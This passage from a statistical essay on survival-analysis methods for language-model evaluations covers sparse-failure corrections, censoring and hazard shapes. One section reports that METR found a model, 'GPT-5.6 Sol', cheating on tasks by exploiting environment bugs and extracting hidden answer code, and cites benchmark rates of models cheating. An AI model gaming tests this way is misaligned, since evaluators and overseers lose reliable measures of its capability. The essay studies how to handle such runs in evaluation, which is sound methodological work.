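Here I(β) is the information in the data about the coefficients. For a single coefficient, it is 1 divided by the squared standard error. The information falls towards zero as log r diverges, so the added term becomes a growing penalty that keeps the estimate finite. At an EPV of 6 to 10, the correction reduced the average bias from 8.4% to 0.4%.

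In the example with models A and B, the correction has the same effect as adding half a failure to each model:

r = (0.5 / 200) / (10.5 / 300) = 0.07

If B had only 20 conversations instead of 200, and still no failures, the estimate would be 0.71. The half failure affects the estimate more because there is less data.

The penalty pulls the ratio towards the value at which each model would account for half of the failures, not towards 1. If A has 300 conversations, that value is 1.5 when B has 200 conversations and 15 when B has 20. Suppose A fails in 15 of 300 conversations and B in one of 20, so that both have a failure rate of 5%. The corrected ratio is then 1.45, which makes B look worse than A although their observed rates are the same. A comparison with very unequal numbers of conversations should therefore give the raw counts beside the corrected ratio.

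Standard errors remain unreliable after the correction, and van Smeden and colleagues instead used confidence intervals from the penalized likelihood. The added half failures also distort the failure rates that a corrected logistic regression predicts, so its intercept needs to be adjusted.

The alternative is to run more conversations until the model fails. *Bring More Data!* found that, in logistic regression, collecting more data until the separation disappeared worked adequately but was less efficient than applying Firth's correction to the original data. Running more conversations costs less than recruiting more patients, so collecting more data is a better option for language models than for clinical trials. It can still be expensive, since at a failure rate of 0.14%, one more failure takes about 700 more conversations on average.

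### Rare predictors in two million patient records

The ten-event rule also fails when a predictor applies to very few people. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, studied Cox regressions for predicting cardiovascular disease, using UK general practice records of over two million patients. They drew 1,000 samples at each of seven EPV levels from 2 to 50 and fitted regressions with 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 predictors. The two smallest regressions used sex and continuous measurements such as age. The larger ones added yes-or-no predictors, including atrial fibrillation, which about 1% of patients had, and kidney disease, which fewer than 0.5% had.

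At an EPV of 2, regressions with seven predictors failed to converge 419 times out of 1,000, and only seven of the twelve-predictor regressions converged. With twelve predictors, an EPV of 2 means 24 events, which would take about 530 patients at the study's event rate of 4.5%. On average, fewer than three of those patients would have kidney disease, and usually none of these would have an event, which again produces separation.

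The rare predictors also affected the other coefficients. An EPV of 10 nearly eliminated the bias for body mass index in the two smallest regressions, but the larger ones needed 20. The variance estimates for atrial fibrillation and kidney disease were poor even at EPVs above 20. When the researchers tested predictions on Scottish patients whose records they had set aside, an EPV of 10 was clearly too low and 25 was better. They recommend an EPV of at least 20 when some predictors are rare, or a penalized regression if that isn't possible.

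In a comparison of language models, the variable that identifies a reliable model behaves like a rare condition, because that model has few failures. The eight-model delayed-reward test had 14,025 failures, so a regression with 50 parameters would have an EPV of 280, but GPT-4o-mini's parameter would still depend on 15 failures.

### Forty-one regressions that did not converge

A regression can fail to converge for reasons unrelated to EPV. Seletkov, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Survival In-Context*, compared survival prediction methods on 58 public data sets. Cox regression without a penalty failed to converge on 41 of them, typically with an error saying that a matrix could not be inverted. Seletkov and colleagues attribute the failures to high collinearity, where some covariates nearly duplicate others, or to a singular matrix, where one covariate is an exact combination of others.

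A shortage of events can't explain most of these failures. The regression failed on the largest data set, from a US cancer registry, which had about 35,000 deaths and 24 covariates, or roughly 1,450 deaths per covariate. It worked on a breast cancer data set with 47 events and 32 covariates, or only about 1.5 events per covariate.

The coding of categories is a more likely cause, although the paper doesn't report this and it is inferred from the published data descriptions. In 41 of the data sets, preprocessing increased the number of covariates, presumably by splitting categorical variables such as tumour stage into separate columns. Cox regression failed on 40 of those 41 and on only one of the other 17. If every category of a variable has its own column, those columns add up to 1 for every patient, and the regression can't estimate their effects separately. The same problem would occur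 in a comparison of nine language models with a column for each, and leaving out one model's column as the reference solves it.

Cox regression with a tuned penalty produced predictions on all 58 data sets and ranked third among 17 entries on both main performance measures. A penalty lets the calculation finish even when the columns are redundant, so it can hide a coding mistake.

### Ridge penalties and partial pooling

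The usual penalty, called ridge, subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. A larger coefficient is therefore favoured only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 1. If the regression has a reference model, penalising the other models' coefficients pulls their hazards towards the reference model's hazard.

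Partial pooling pulls each model's estimated hazard toward the group average. It treats the models' hazards as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's average and spread from the data. The less the models seem to differ, the more strongly it pulls their estimates toward the average.

Suppose that the average hazard across a group of models is 2% per turn, with a standard deviation between models of 1.4 percentage points. If the hazards follow a gamma distribution, partial pooling amounts to giving each model two extra failures in 100 extra turns:

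pooled hazard = (failures + 2) / (turns at risk + 100)

| Failures | Turns at risk | Raw hazard | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.50% | 0.80% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.50% | 0.54% |
| 4 | 50 | 8.0% | 4.0% |

The main advantage of pooling is that it gives a usable estimate for the model with no failures. The second and third models have the same raw hazard, but after pooling, the estimate for the one with two failures is about 50% higher than for the one with 20. Pooling halves the last model's estimated hazard, which is a more serious error if its true hazard is as high as the raw estimate.

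A model's pooled hazard also depends on which other models are in the study. If an evaluator kept the 100 extra turns but added several poor models that raised the average to 4%, the second model's pooled hazard would rise from 0.8% to 1.2% with no change in its behaviour. Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average when the models resemble one another, so they suit describing the whole group. For a claim that a particular model is safe, the raw count and its interval are better evidence.

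### A formula for prediction

A regression that fits a small data set usually exaggerates the differences between individuals, and its predictions are then too extreme for new cases. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed replacing the ten-event rule with a calculation of how much exaggeration to expect. They developed it for both binary and time-to-event outcomes and published the full method in 2019. Its central formula is

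n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of patients, p is the number of parameters, and R² is the share of variation that the regression should explain, as measured by the Cox–Snell version of R². S is the shrinkage factor, which is the number the coefficients would need to be multiplied by to suit new patients. An S of 0.9 allows the coefficients to be exaggerated by about 10%.

*Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* applied the method to coronary artery disease, with 32 parameters, an R² of 0.15 and an S of 0.9. The formula gives 1,756 patients, with 183 expected to have an event, or 5.7 events per parameter. For long COVID, *Development and validation of a prognostic model* used 12 parameters, the same R² and a stricter S of 0.932, which gave 1,006 patients and about 222 events, or 18 per parameter. *A study protocol for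 a predictive model to assess population‑based risk*, which concerns complications of pregnancy, needed 7.9 events per parameter.

The first two results differ by a factor of three mainly because the formula calculates the number of patients needed. With R² and S fixed, each parameter requires the same number of patients, so the required EPV rises with the event rate. The event rate was about 10% in the coronary study and 22% in the long COVID study.

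*A study protocol for the validation of a prognostic model* describes two further requirements of the full method. The R² on the original data should exceed the R² adjusted for exaggeration by no more than 0.05, and the estimate of the overall risk should be precise. None of the method's requirements guarantees that any single coefficient is accurate.

Researchers also need to count every parameter they considered. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* had 136 events and 23 candidate predictors, an EPV of 5.9. After an automatic selection kept five predictors, the paper recalculated the EPV as 27.2 and judged the sample adequate. But the selection used the same patients' data, so the search through all 23 candidates still affected the result. Ogundimu and colleagues define EPV by the number of candidate predictors for this reason.

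### The rule applied to 53 parameters

It is unclear whether the 53-parameter regression satisfies the ten-event rule, because it is unclear how many conversations it used. In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed, or 63%. At that rate, if the whole study used 700 conversations, the 80% set aside for training would contain about 350 failures, or about seven per parameter. If the study used 4,600, the training set would contain about 2,300 failures, or over 40 per parameter.

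For comparing the nine models, the ratio of failures to parameters within each model matters more than the overall ratio. Every model except the reference seems to have five parameters of its own: one for its general level of risk, three for drift and one for message length. Under the ten-event rule, each of these models therefore needs 50 training failures. The smaller estimate of the data gives an average of 39 per model and the larger one about 260, but a steady model could have far fewer than the average. The counts for GPT-4o in *Firm or Fickle?* confirm only 59 failed conversations, and an 80% training share of those would be about 47.

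Even with 50 failures, the 95% interval for one model's drift effect would extend at least about 24% below the estimated hazard ratio and 32% above it. The number of failures needed to detect a difference between two models requires a separate calculation.

Li and colleagues applied a ridge penalty to the interactions and chose its strength by cross-validation, so the 53 parameters are not entirely free and the ten-event rule is too strict for them. The parameter count suggests that one model serves as the reference. If so, the shared drift effect would be that model's, and the penalty would pull the estimates for the other eight towards it. The estimates for the models with the fewest failures would move furthest, so those models' apparent sensitivity to drift would depend partly on which model the researchers chose as the reference.

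## Discarded runs and sampling budgets: when censoring depends on risk

Standard survival methods assume that conversations that drop out have the same future risk as those that continue, at least among conversations with the same recorded covariates. Censoring is informative when it is related to the conversation's risk of failure. Collecting more data then narrows the interval around the wrong estimate but does not remove the bias.

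*Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the independent censoring assumption. Censoring is completely independent if the point at which observation stops is unrelated to both the covariates and the failure time. It is conditionally independent if the stopping point may depend on the covariates but is unrelated to the failure time among cases with the same covariates. An evaluator who allows 20 turns for easy prompts and five for hard ones meets only the conditional version, so the analysis has to account for difficulty. Stopping a conversation because the answers are getting worse violates both versions.

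Evaluators can't tell from the records alone whether the assumption holds, because nobody sees what would have happened after the last turn. They have to judge it from the reasons conversations ended.

### Three time horizons for one model

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) describes tests of Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had to choose how to treat runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of agent software.

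METR summarizes a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures difficulty and not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

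P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the task length, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the probability of success is 1/2.

Software and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review them before METR finalizes the scores. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

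| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

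### What discarding assumes

When Sol cheats, METR can't observe whether it would have solved the task honestly. The honest attempt ended without a failure when the cheating began. The run is similar to a conversation that a user abandons, and discarding it is a form of censoring.

Discarding the cheating runs would be harmless if, without cheating, Sol would have succeeded in them as often as in its other runs on tasks of similar length. That may not be true, because a model that can solve a task has less need to look for a hidden answer. METR doesn't report whether Sol cheated more on tasks it would otherwise have failed, but an invented example shows the possible effect. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks and, without cheating, would solve 30 and fail 70. It cheats in three of the 30 and in 35 of the 70.

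| Treatment of the 38 cheating runs | Successes | Runs counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 27 | 100 | 27% |
| Discard | 27 | 62 | 44% |
| Count as successes | 65 | 100 | 65% |

The true rate is 30%, so discarding runs overstates it by almost half. If the model had cheated equally often in both groups, discarding runs would have given the correct 30%, but less precisely.

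Counting every cheating run as a failure gives the lowest possible honest success rate, and counting every one as a success gives the highest. The corresponding horizons, 11.3 hours and over 270 hours, roughly bracket Sol's honest ability. They are not strict bounds, because extra failures on short tasks can flatten the fitted curve and raise the horizon instead of lowering it.

If the question is how often Sol delivers a legitimate solution, cheating counts as a failure and no data are missing. But METR was mainly measuring capability, partly to judge whether Sol could automate AI research. A model that cheats on a task may still be able to solve it, so counting the run as a failure can understate its capability. In a safety evaluation, understating a capability is more dangerous than overstating it.

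### An upper limit of 11,400 hours

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The limit is this high because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The estimate requires the fitted success curve to fall to 50%, which happens only if the model fails on long tasks.

In a simplified example, a model succeeds in 80% of one-hour tasks, and the evaluator has 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through the two success rates gives the following horizons.

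| Failures in 20 long runs | Success rate on long tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 8.5 hours |
| 10 | 50% | 16 hours |
| 8 | 60% | 50 hours |
| 6 | 70% | 1,250 hours |
| 4 | 80% | none |

Having six failures instead of eight multiplies the horizon by 25. With four failures, the curve is flat and never reaches 50%. An interval has to include the horizons consistent with the data, so when few failures remain, its upper limit can be almost any number.

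METR's task suite has few long tasks to begin with. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and that METR measured human times for only five of them. An earlier version of the suite had 14 tasks that long. With the larger suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. For Sol, the upper limit is 3.5 times the estimate when METR counts cheating runs as failures and about 160 times when it discards them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

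Results in a narrow range of task lengths can also lower the estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated 50% horizon was 59 minutes. It solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, and these failures lowered the whole curve.

Reporting the 80% horizon instead would only partly avoid the problem. METR (2026) explains in a note on the limitations of time horizons that the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons are not independent estimates, because the same two parameters determine all three. But the 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, where there is more data, so losing long runs should affect it less.

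To interpret the result, METR used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. A more direct remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the task, which replaces the missing outcome with a real one. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

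Without such reruns, models are harder to compare because some cheat far more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety on which Claude Opus 5.5 cheated with a probability of 11%, Muse Spark 1.3 with 39% and Grok with 78%. At similar rates on another test, discarding the runs with cheating would leave 89 of every 100 runs for Claude and 22 for Grok, and the mix of tasks would probably differ between the two. An evaluator should report each model's cheating rate by task length, so that readers can see which results are missing.

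Longer tasks can also supply the failures needed for the curve, provided that models attempt them honestly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

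### Uneven sampling budgets

Evaluators can also create informative censoring through the way they divide their budget. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many responses a model gives to the same prompt before the first unsafe one. Each response corresponds to a turn, and the first unsafe response is the failure. Unsafe responses may be so rare that the evaluator's sampling budget for a prompt runs out before one appears, in which case the prompt is right-censored.

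Suppose half the prompts are risky, with an unsafe response 1 time in 100, and half are safe, with one 1 time in 10,000. An evaluator who wants to find as many unsafe responses as possible samples 500 responses to each risky prompt and 50 to each safe one. On average, a risky prompt gives five unsafe responses and a safe prompt gives 0.005. The pooled rate is

(5 + 0.005) / (500 + 50) = 0.91%

The average of the two prompts' rates is only 0.51%. Pooling the responses nearly doubles that figure because 10 of every 11 come from risky prompts.

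To correct this, the evaluator can weight each response by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample. Compared with a full budget of 500, safe prompts have a tenth of their responses in the sample, so each of these counts ten times:

(5 + 10 × 0.005) / (500 + 10 × 50) = 0.51%

This works because each prompt's failure rate is the same for every response. The error is larger, and harder to correct, when the evaluator wants to know what share of prompts give an unsafe response within 500 attempts. The true share is 99.3% for risky prompts and 4.9% for safe ones, or 52% overall. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 99% overall, because only risky prompts remain in the at-risk set after response 50 and the method assumes that the safe prompts would have failed at the same rate from then on.

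Weighting can't correct this estimate, because the weight for a prompt is 1 divided by its probability of remaining uncensored, and for a safe prompt that probability is zero after response 50. The evaluator needs to change the design, for example by choosing a tenth of the safe prompts at random and sampling 500 responses to each, and none to the rest. The expected number of responses stays the same. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, the results would be as follows.

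| | Risky prompts | Safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected failures within 500 responses | 993 | 4.9 |
| Weight | 1 | 10 |
| Weighted failures | 993 | 49 |

Without weights, the failure rate is 998/1,100, or 91%. With weights, it is 1,042/2,000, or 52%, which is correct.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. If the evaluator sampled only 1% of the safe prompts, about ten, each would have a weight of 100. In 61% of repetitions, none of them would produce an unsafe response and the estimate would be too low. Each unsafe response would raise the overall estimate by five percentage points. The standard error would be about 3.5 points, compared with 1.1 when the evaluator samples a tenth of the safe prompts. The precision again depends on a small number of observed failures, and weighting does not increase that number.

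### A lower bound for each prompt

Davidov and colleagues use these weights to calculate, for each prompt, a lower bound on when the first unsafe response will occur. They aim for the bound to hold for 90% of new prompts. If the risk were known, the bound would be easy to calculate. For a prompt that produces an unsafe response 1 time in 100, it would be the 11th response, because the chance of ten safe responses in a row is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. For a prompt that produces one 1 time in 10,000, it would be the 1,054th.

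In practice, a regression has to predict the risk from the text of the prompt, and its predictions may be wrong. The method therefore checks them on separate calibration prompts. For any percentage τ, the regression gives a number of responses q within which it expects a share τ of first failures. The method estimates how often failures actually come before q:

miss rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × mᵢ

Here n is the number of calibration prompts. The term mᵢ is 1 if prompt i had a budget of at least q and failed before q, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the probability that the prompt's budget was at least q. The method chooses the largest τ for which this miss rate is at most 10% both at τ and at every smaller value. If the regression is too optimistic, its 10% prediction may miss 16% of the time, so the method might use its 6% prediction instead.

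The evaluator must set each prompt's budget before sampling begins. The budget may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. The evaluator may stop at the first unsafe response, since that is the failure itself, but stopping early because a prompt's responses look harmless would make the censoring informative.

Davidov and colleagues also optimize the budgets. For each prompt, they calculate how many responses the check needs and then draw either all of them or none, since a smaller number would be wasted. They choose each prompt's sampling probability to minimize the average weight, because the variance of the estimated miss rate grows with that average. The best probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses needed, capped at 1.

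Suppose half the prompts need 11 responses and half need 1,054, and the budget averages 50 per prompt. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that gives each prompt the same expected budget.

| Rule | Sampled, if 11 needed | Sampled, if 1,054 needed | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same expected budget | 100% | 4.7% | 11.0 |
| Square-root rule | 84% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

The simpler rule also leaves part of the budget unused, because a prompt that needs 11 responses can't use 50.

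To limit the largest weight, Davidov and colleagues cap the number of responses for any prompt. The cap also limits the bound, however safe the prompt is. With a maximum weight of 2, as in their experiment on real prompts, no bound can exceed twice the average budget. For example, an evaluator with an average budget of ten responses per prompt can't certify any prompt beyond 20 responses.

### The guarantee and the experiments

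The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. With probability 1 − δ, the share of new prompts that stay safe up to their bound is at least 90% minus

√((2γ² + 5) / n × ln(1/δ))

where γ is the maximum weight. The guarantee holds even if the regression is poor or if successive responses to a prompt depend on one another. It requires the calibration prompts and the new prompts to be random draws from the same population.

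In the experiment on real prompts, the maximum weight γ was 2 and the number of calibration prompts n was about 19,900. With δ at 5%, the formula subtracts 4.4 percentage points, so the guaranteed share is 85.6%. For a simulated experiment with 45,000 calibration prompts and a maximum weight of 10, the guaranteed share is 78.3%. Davidov and colleagues also tried a maximum weight of 100, but the formula then subtracts more than 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

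The results were better than these minimums. In the simulation, 90% of the 100,000 prompts had a failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the rest between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The optimized method stayed close to the 90% target at average budgets from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt, and its results varied least over 20 repetitions. Uncorrected predictions and a simpler method with random budgets unrelated to the prompts both missed the target. The simpler method fell well short when budgets were small.

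The real prompts were the first halves of 99,442 sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing toxic language. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million completions with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, and used an automatic classifier to label each as toxic or not. The optimized method again came close to 90%. The uncorrected predictions were too cautious here, giving lower bounds than necessary. The researchers note that they treated the classifier's labels as correct, so the bounds apply to completions the classifier labels toxic, not to those a person would.

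The 90% is an average over all prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for prompts chosen because their bounds are especially high or low, so we can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of them are safe up to their bounds. Comparing two models by their average bounds also needs care, because the bounds rise with the budget and depend on how well the regression predicts. Both models need at least the same prompts and the same average budget.

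### When users leave

With records of real users, the evaluator does not control when conversations end, and the log rarely shows whether a user left satisfied or because of a bad answer. The evaluator can still use weighting, but has to estimate each user's probability of staying from recorded facts such as topic and reply length. Candès, Lei and Ren propose a method for this situation that is approximately valid if either the censoring or the failure times are estimated well. Neither estimate can account for reasons for leaving that aren't recorded in the log.

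The first step is to check the last reply in each conversation. If a wrong answer drove the user away, the conversation failed at that turn and is not censored. The difficult cases are conversations where the answers were getting worse but none had yet met the definition of a failure.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations with model A, with a horizon of three turns.

| Turn | At risk | Failures | Hazard | Users leaving afterwards |
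|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 150 |
| 2 | 800 | 40 | 5% | 160 |
| 3 | 600 | 30 | 5% | – |

There were 120 failures, and 310 users left early. The failure rate by turn 3 is therefore between 12%, if none of those 310 conversations would have failed, and 43%, if all of them would have. The Kaplan–Meier estimate applies the same 5% hazard per turn to everyone, which gives 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, near the lower end of that range.

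Another option is to treat leaving as a competing event, meaning an event that prevents the failure from being observed or from happening at all. The evaluator then estimates the share of all conversations that fail before the user leaves. This share, the cumulative incidence, is the sum over turns of the probability of reaching the turn multiplied by its hazard:

1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 12%

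The result equals the best-case bound here, but it measures how many users actually met a failure, so it requires no assumption about what would have happened to those who left. Of all users, 12% met a failure, 31% left first and 57% completed three turns without one. This is the right figure for a company that wants to know how many users receive a bad answer. It is a poor measure of reliability on its own, because it can fall when a model drives users away before it fails.

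Suppose model B also has 1,000 conversations, with 150 failures and 50 early departures. Its cumulative incidence is 15%, higher than A's 12%, but A lost six times as many users. If everyone had stayed, the failure rate would be between 12% and 43% for A and between 15% and 20% for B, so we cannot tell from the log which model would fail less often. Model A would reach B's minimum of 15% if the users who left A faced a hazard of 6.7% per turn instead of 5%. A difference that small is plausible if some of them left because of poor answers.

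For most comparisons based on user logs, it is probably best to publish the cumulative incidence of both failure and departure, along with the best-case and worst-case bounds. If the bounds are too wide, the evaluator can choose some of the abandoned conversations at random and continue them with scripted messages. If ten of 50 continued conversations with A failed by turn 3, the estimated failure rate for all 310 abandoned conversations would be 20%, and A's overall rate would be 18.2%. A 95% Wilson interval for the ten in 50 puts the overall rate between 15.5% and 22.2%, a much narrower range than the best-case and worst-case bounds of 12% and 43%. The scripted messages would need to resemble what the users who left would have written, which is hardest to judge for those who left annoyed.

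## Many conversations from few prompts: repeated runs and the shape of the hazard

An evaluator who needs more failures can write new prompts or rerun the old ones. Rerunning takes less work, but it adds little to an estimate of the overall failure rate if the prompts differ widely in difficulty. It is much more useful for finding out whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a conversation goes on.

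Suppose half the prompts in a test are hard, with a hazard of 30% at every turn, and half are easy, with a hazard of 2% at every turn. The evaluator runs one conversation per prompt and pools the results.

| Turn | Hard prompts among those at risk | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 42% | 13.7% |
| 3 | 34% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 27% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 21% | 7.8% |

The pooled hazard halves in five turns, even though no conversation becomes safer, because conversations from the hard prompts fail first and leave the at-risk set. Demographers use the term "frailty" for such hidden differences in risk.

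Now suppose a second model has the same hazard on each kind of prompt, but only 20% of its prompts are hard. Its pooled hazard falls from 7.6% to 3.7% as the conversation goes on, so it looks about twice as safe as the first model at every turn.

### Ord's two accounts

The same question has come up about AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed METR's success rates on 170 tasks. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard for each minute a human would need for the task, perhaps because a long task is a chain of subtasks and failing any one fails the whole task.

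If the hazard is constant, the probability of success falls exponentially with task length. Doubling the length squares that probability, and METR's 50% time horizon is a half-life. The 80% horizon should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In Ord's informal comparison, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

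In February 2026, Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted Weibull curves:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long tasks can get before success becomes unlikely. The shape k is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a falling one and above 1 for a rising one. k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. Ord took this as evidence that hazards decline as a task goes on.

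But the 2025 paper had already noted in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make a constant hazard look like a falling one.

### Why the curve cannot show the hazard within a task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turns that footnote into a proof. In METR's success curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), h is the 50% horizon and b the steepness. The case b = 1 is easy to check by hand. Give every task a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate is then

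∫ e^(−λt) × h e^(−λh) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is exactly METR's curve. With a one-hour horizon, the pooled hazard falls from 1/60 per minute at the start to 1/120 per minute at one hour, while each task's hazard stays constant.

Zhao shows that any METR curve with b of 1 or less can arise from constant hazards in this way. More generally, if every task's hazard has Weibull shape k and the hazards differ between tasks only by a multiplier, a METR curve of steepness b is compatible with every k from b upwards. Under the same assumptions, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with every k from 0.6 upwards, which includes falling, constant and rising hazards within tasks. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards (a true shape of 1) and mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, and adding more tasks would make that estimate more precise without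 correcting it.

### What a second run adds

Suppose an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks. If it has a 50% chance of solving each task, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. We can therefore estimate how much the chance of success varies between tasks by checking how often repeated runs agree, which we can't do with a single run of each task.

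Repeated runs also help show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. With a constant hazard λ, the probability that two runs of length t both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt), the same as for one run of length 2t. This holds for every λ, so it also holds for any mixture of tasks with different constant hazards. If the hazard is constant within each task, two successes in two runs of a one-hour task should therefore be exactly as common as one success in a single run of a two-hour task.

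If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and two one-hour successes are more common than one two-hour success. If it falls, they are less common. For Weibull hazards, Zhao's formula is

P(both runs succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

where S is the single-run success curve. The number 1/k counts how many times the task length has to double before one run is as hard as two. It is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a rising hazard and above 1 for a falling one. The table applies the formula to an agent with a one-hour horizon and a METR curve of steepness 0.8.

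| Hazard within a task | k | Both runs succeed on one-hour tasks | Length at which one run is equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% | 2.4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 36% | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 43% | 1.4 hours |

All three rows have the same single-run curve at every task length.

### METR's repeated runs

When METR runs an agent on the same task several times, the results agree more often than they would if the runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. They would expect about 60% if only task length and the agent's ability mattered.

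Zhao used this agreement to estimate 1/k from METR's two public releases, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. For each model, Zhao fitted a logistic curve to the share of successful runs and measured how far that curve had to shift to match the share of pairs in which both runs succeeded. If four of six runs succeed, for example, both runs succeed in (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 40%, of pairs. The analysis covers 33 models in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1. These are the results for the four models with horizons of at least 100 minutes in both releases.

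| Model | 1/k in TH1.0 (95% interval) | 1/k in TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.39 (0.18–0.71) | 0.52 (0.28–0.85) |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 (0.11–0.48) | 0.46 (0.26–0.77) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.45 (0.20–0.80) | 0.36 (0.21–0.56) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.58) | 0.52 (0.27–0.85) |

All eight intervals lie below 1, which suggests rising hazards. No model in either release had an interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence for the decline that Ord inferred. Zhao adds that failing to detect a decline does not rule one out.

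The evidence for rising hazards is weaker than the table suggests. Runs that start together may share a server fault, which would make their results similar for reasons unrelated to the task and lower 1/k. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches. In TH1.0, all five models with long horizons still had intervals for 1/k below 1, but in TH1.1 only three of the five that could be tested did.

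The source of the human times matters more. METR timed people on some tasks and relied on estimates for others. With timed tasks only, none of the ten long-horizon models in TH1.1 had an interval below 1. The median of 1/k across models was 0.78 for timed tasks, 0.98 for estimated ones, and 0.66 for all tasks together. Because the combined median is lower than both of the others, mixing the two kinds of task may have produced some of the apparent rise, although the three medians cover slightly different sets of models.

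To interpret k as a change in risk during a task, Zhao has to assume that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. No analysis of these data can test that assumption, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without it, a k above 1 might only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Nguyen and Fithian give some reason for caution, since they found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several lengths and running each version repeatedly.

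### A direct check for conversations

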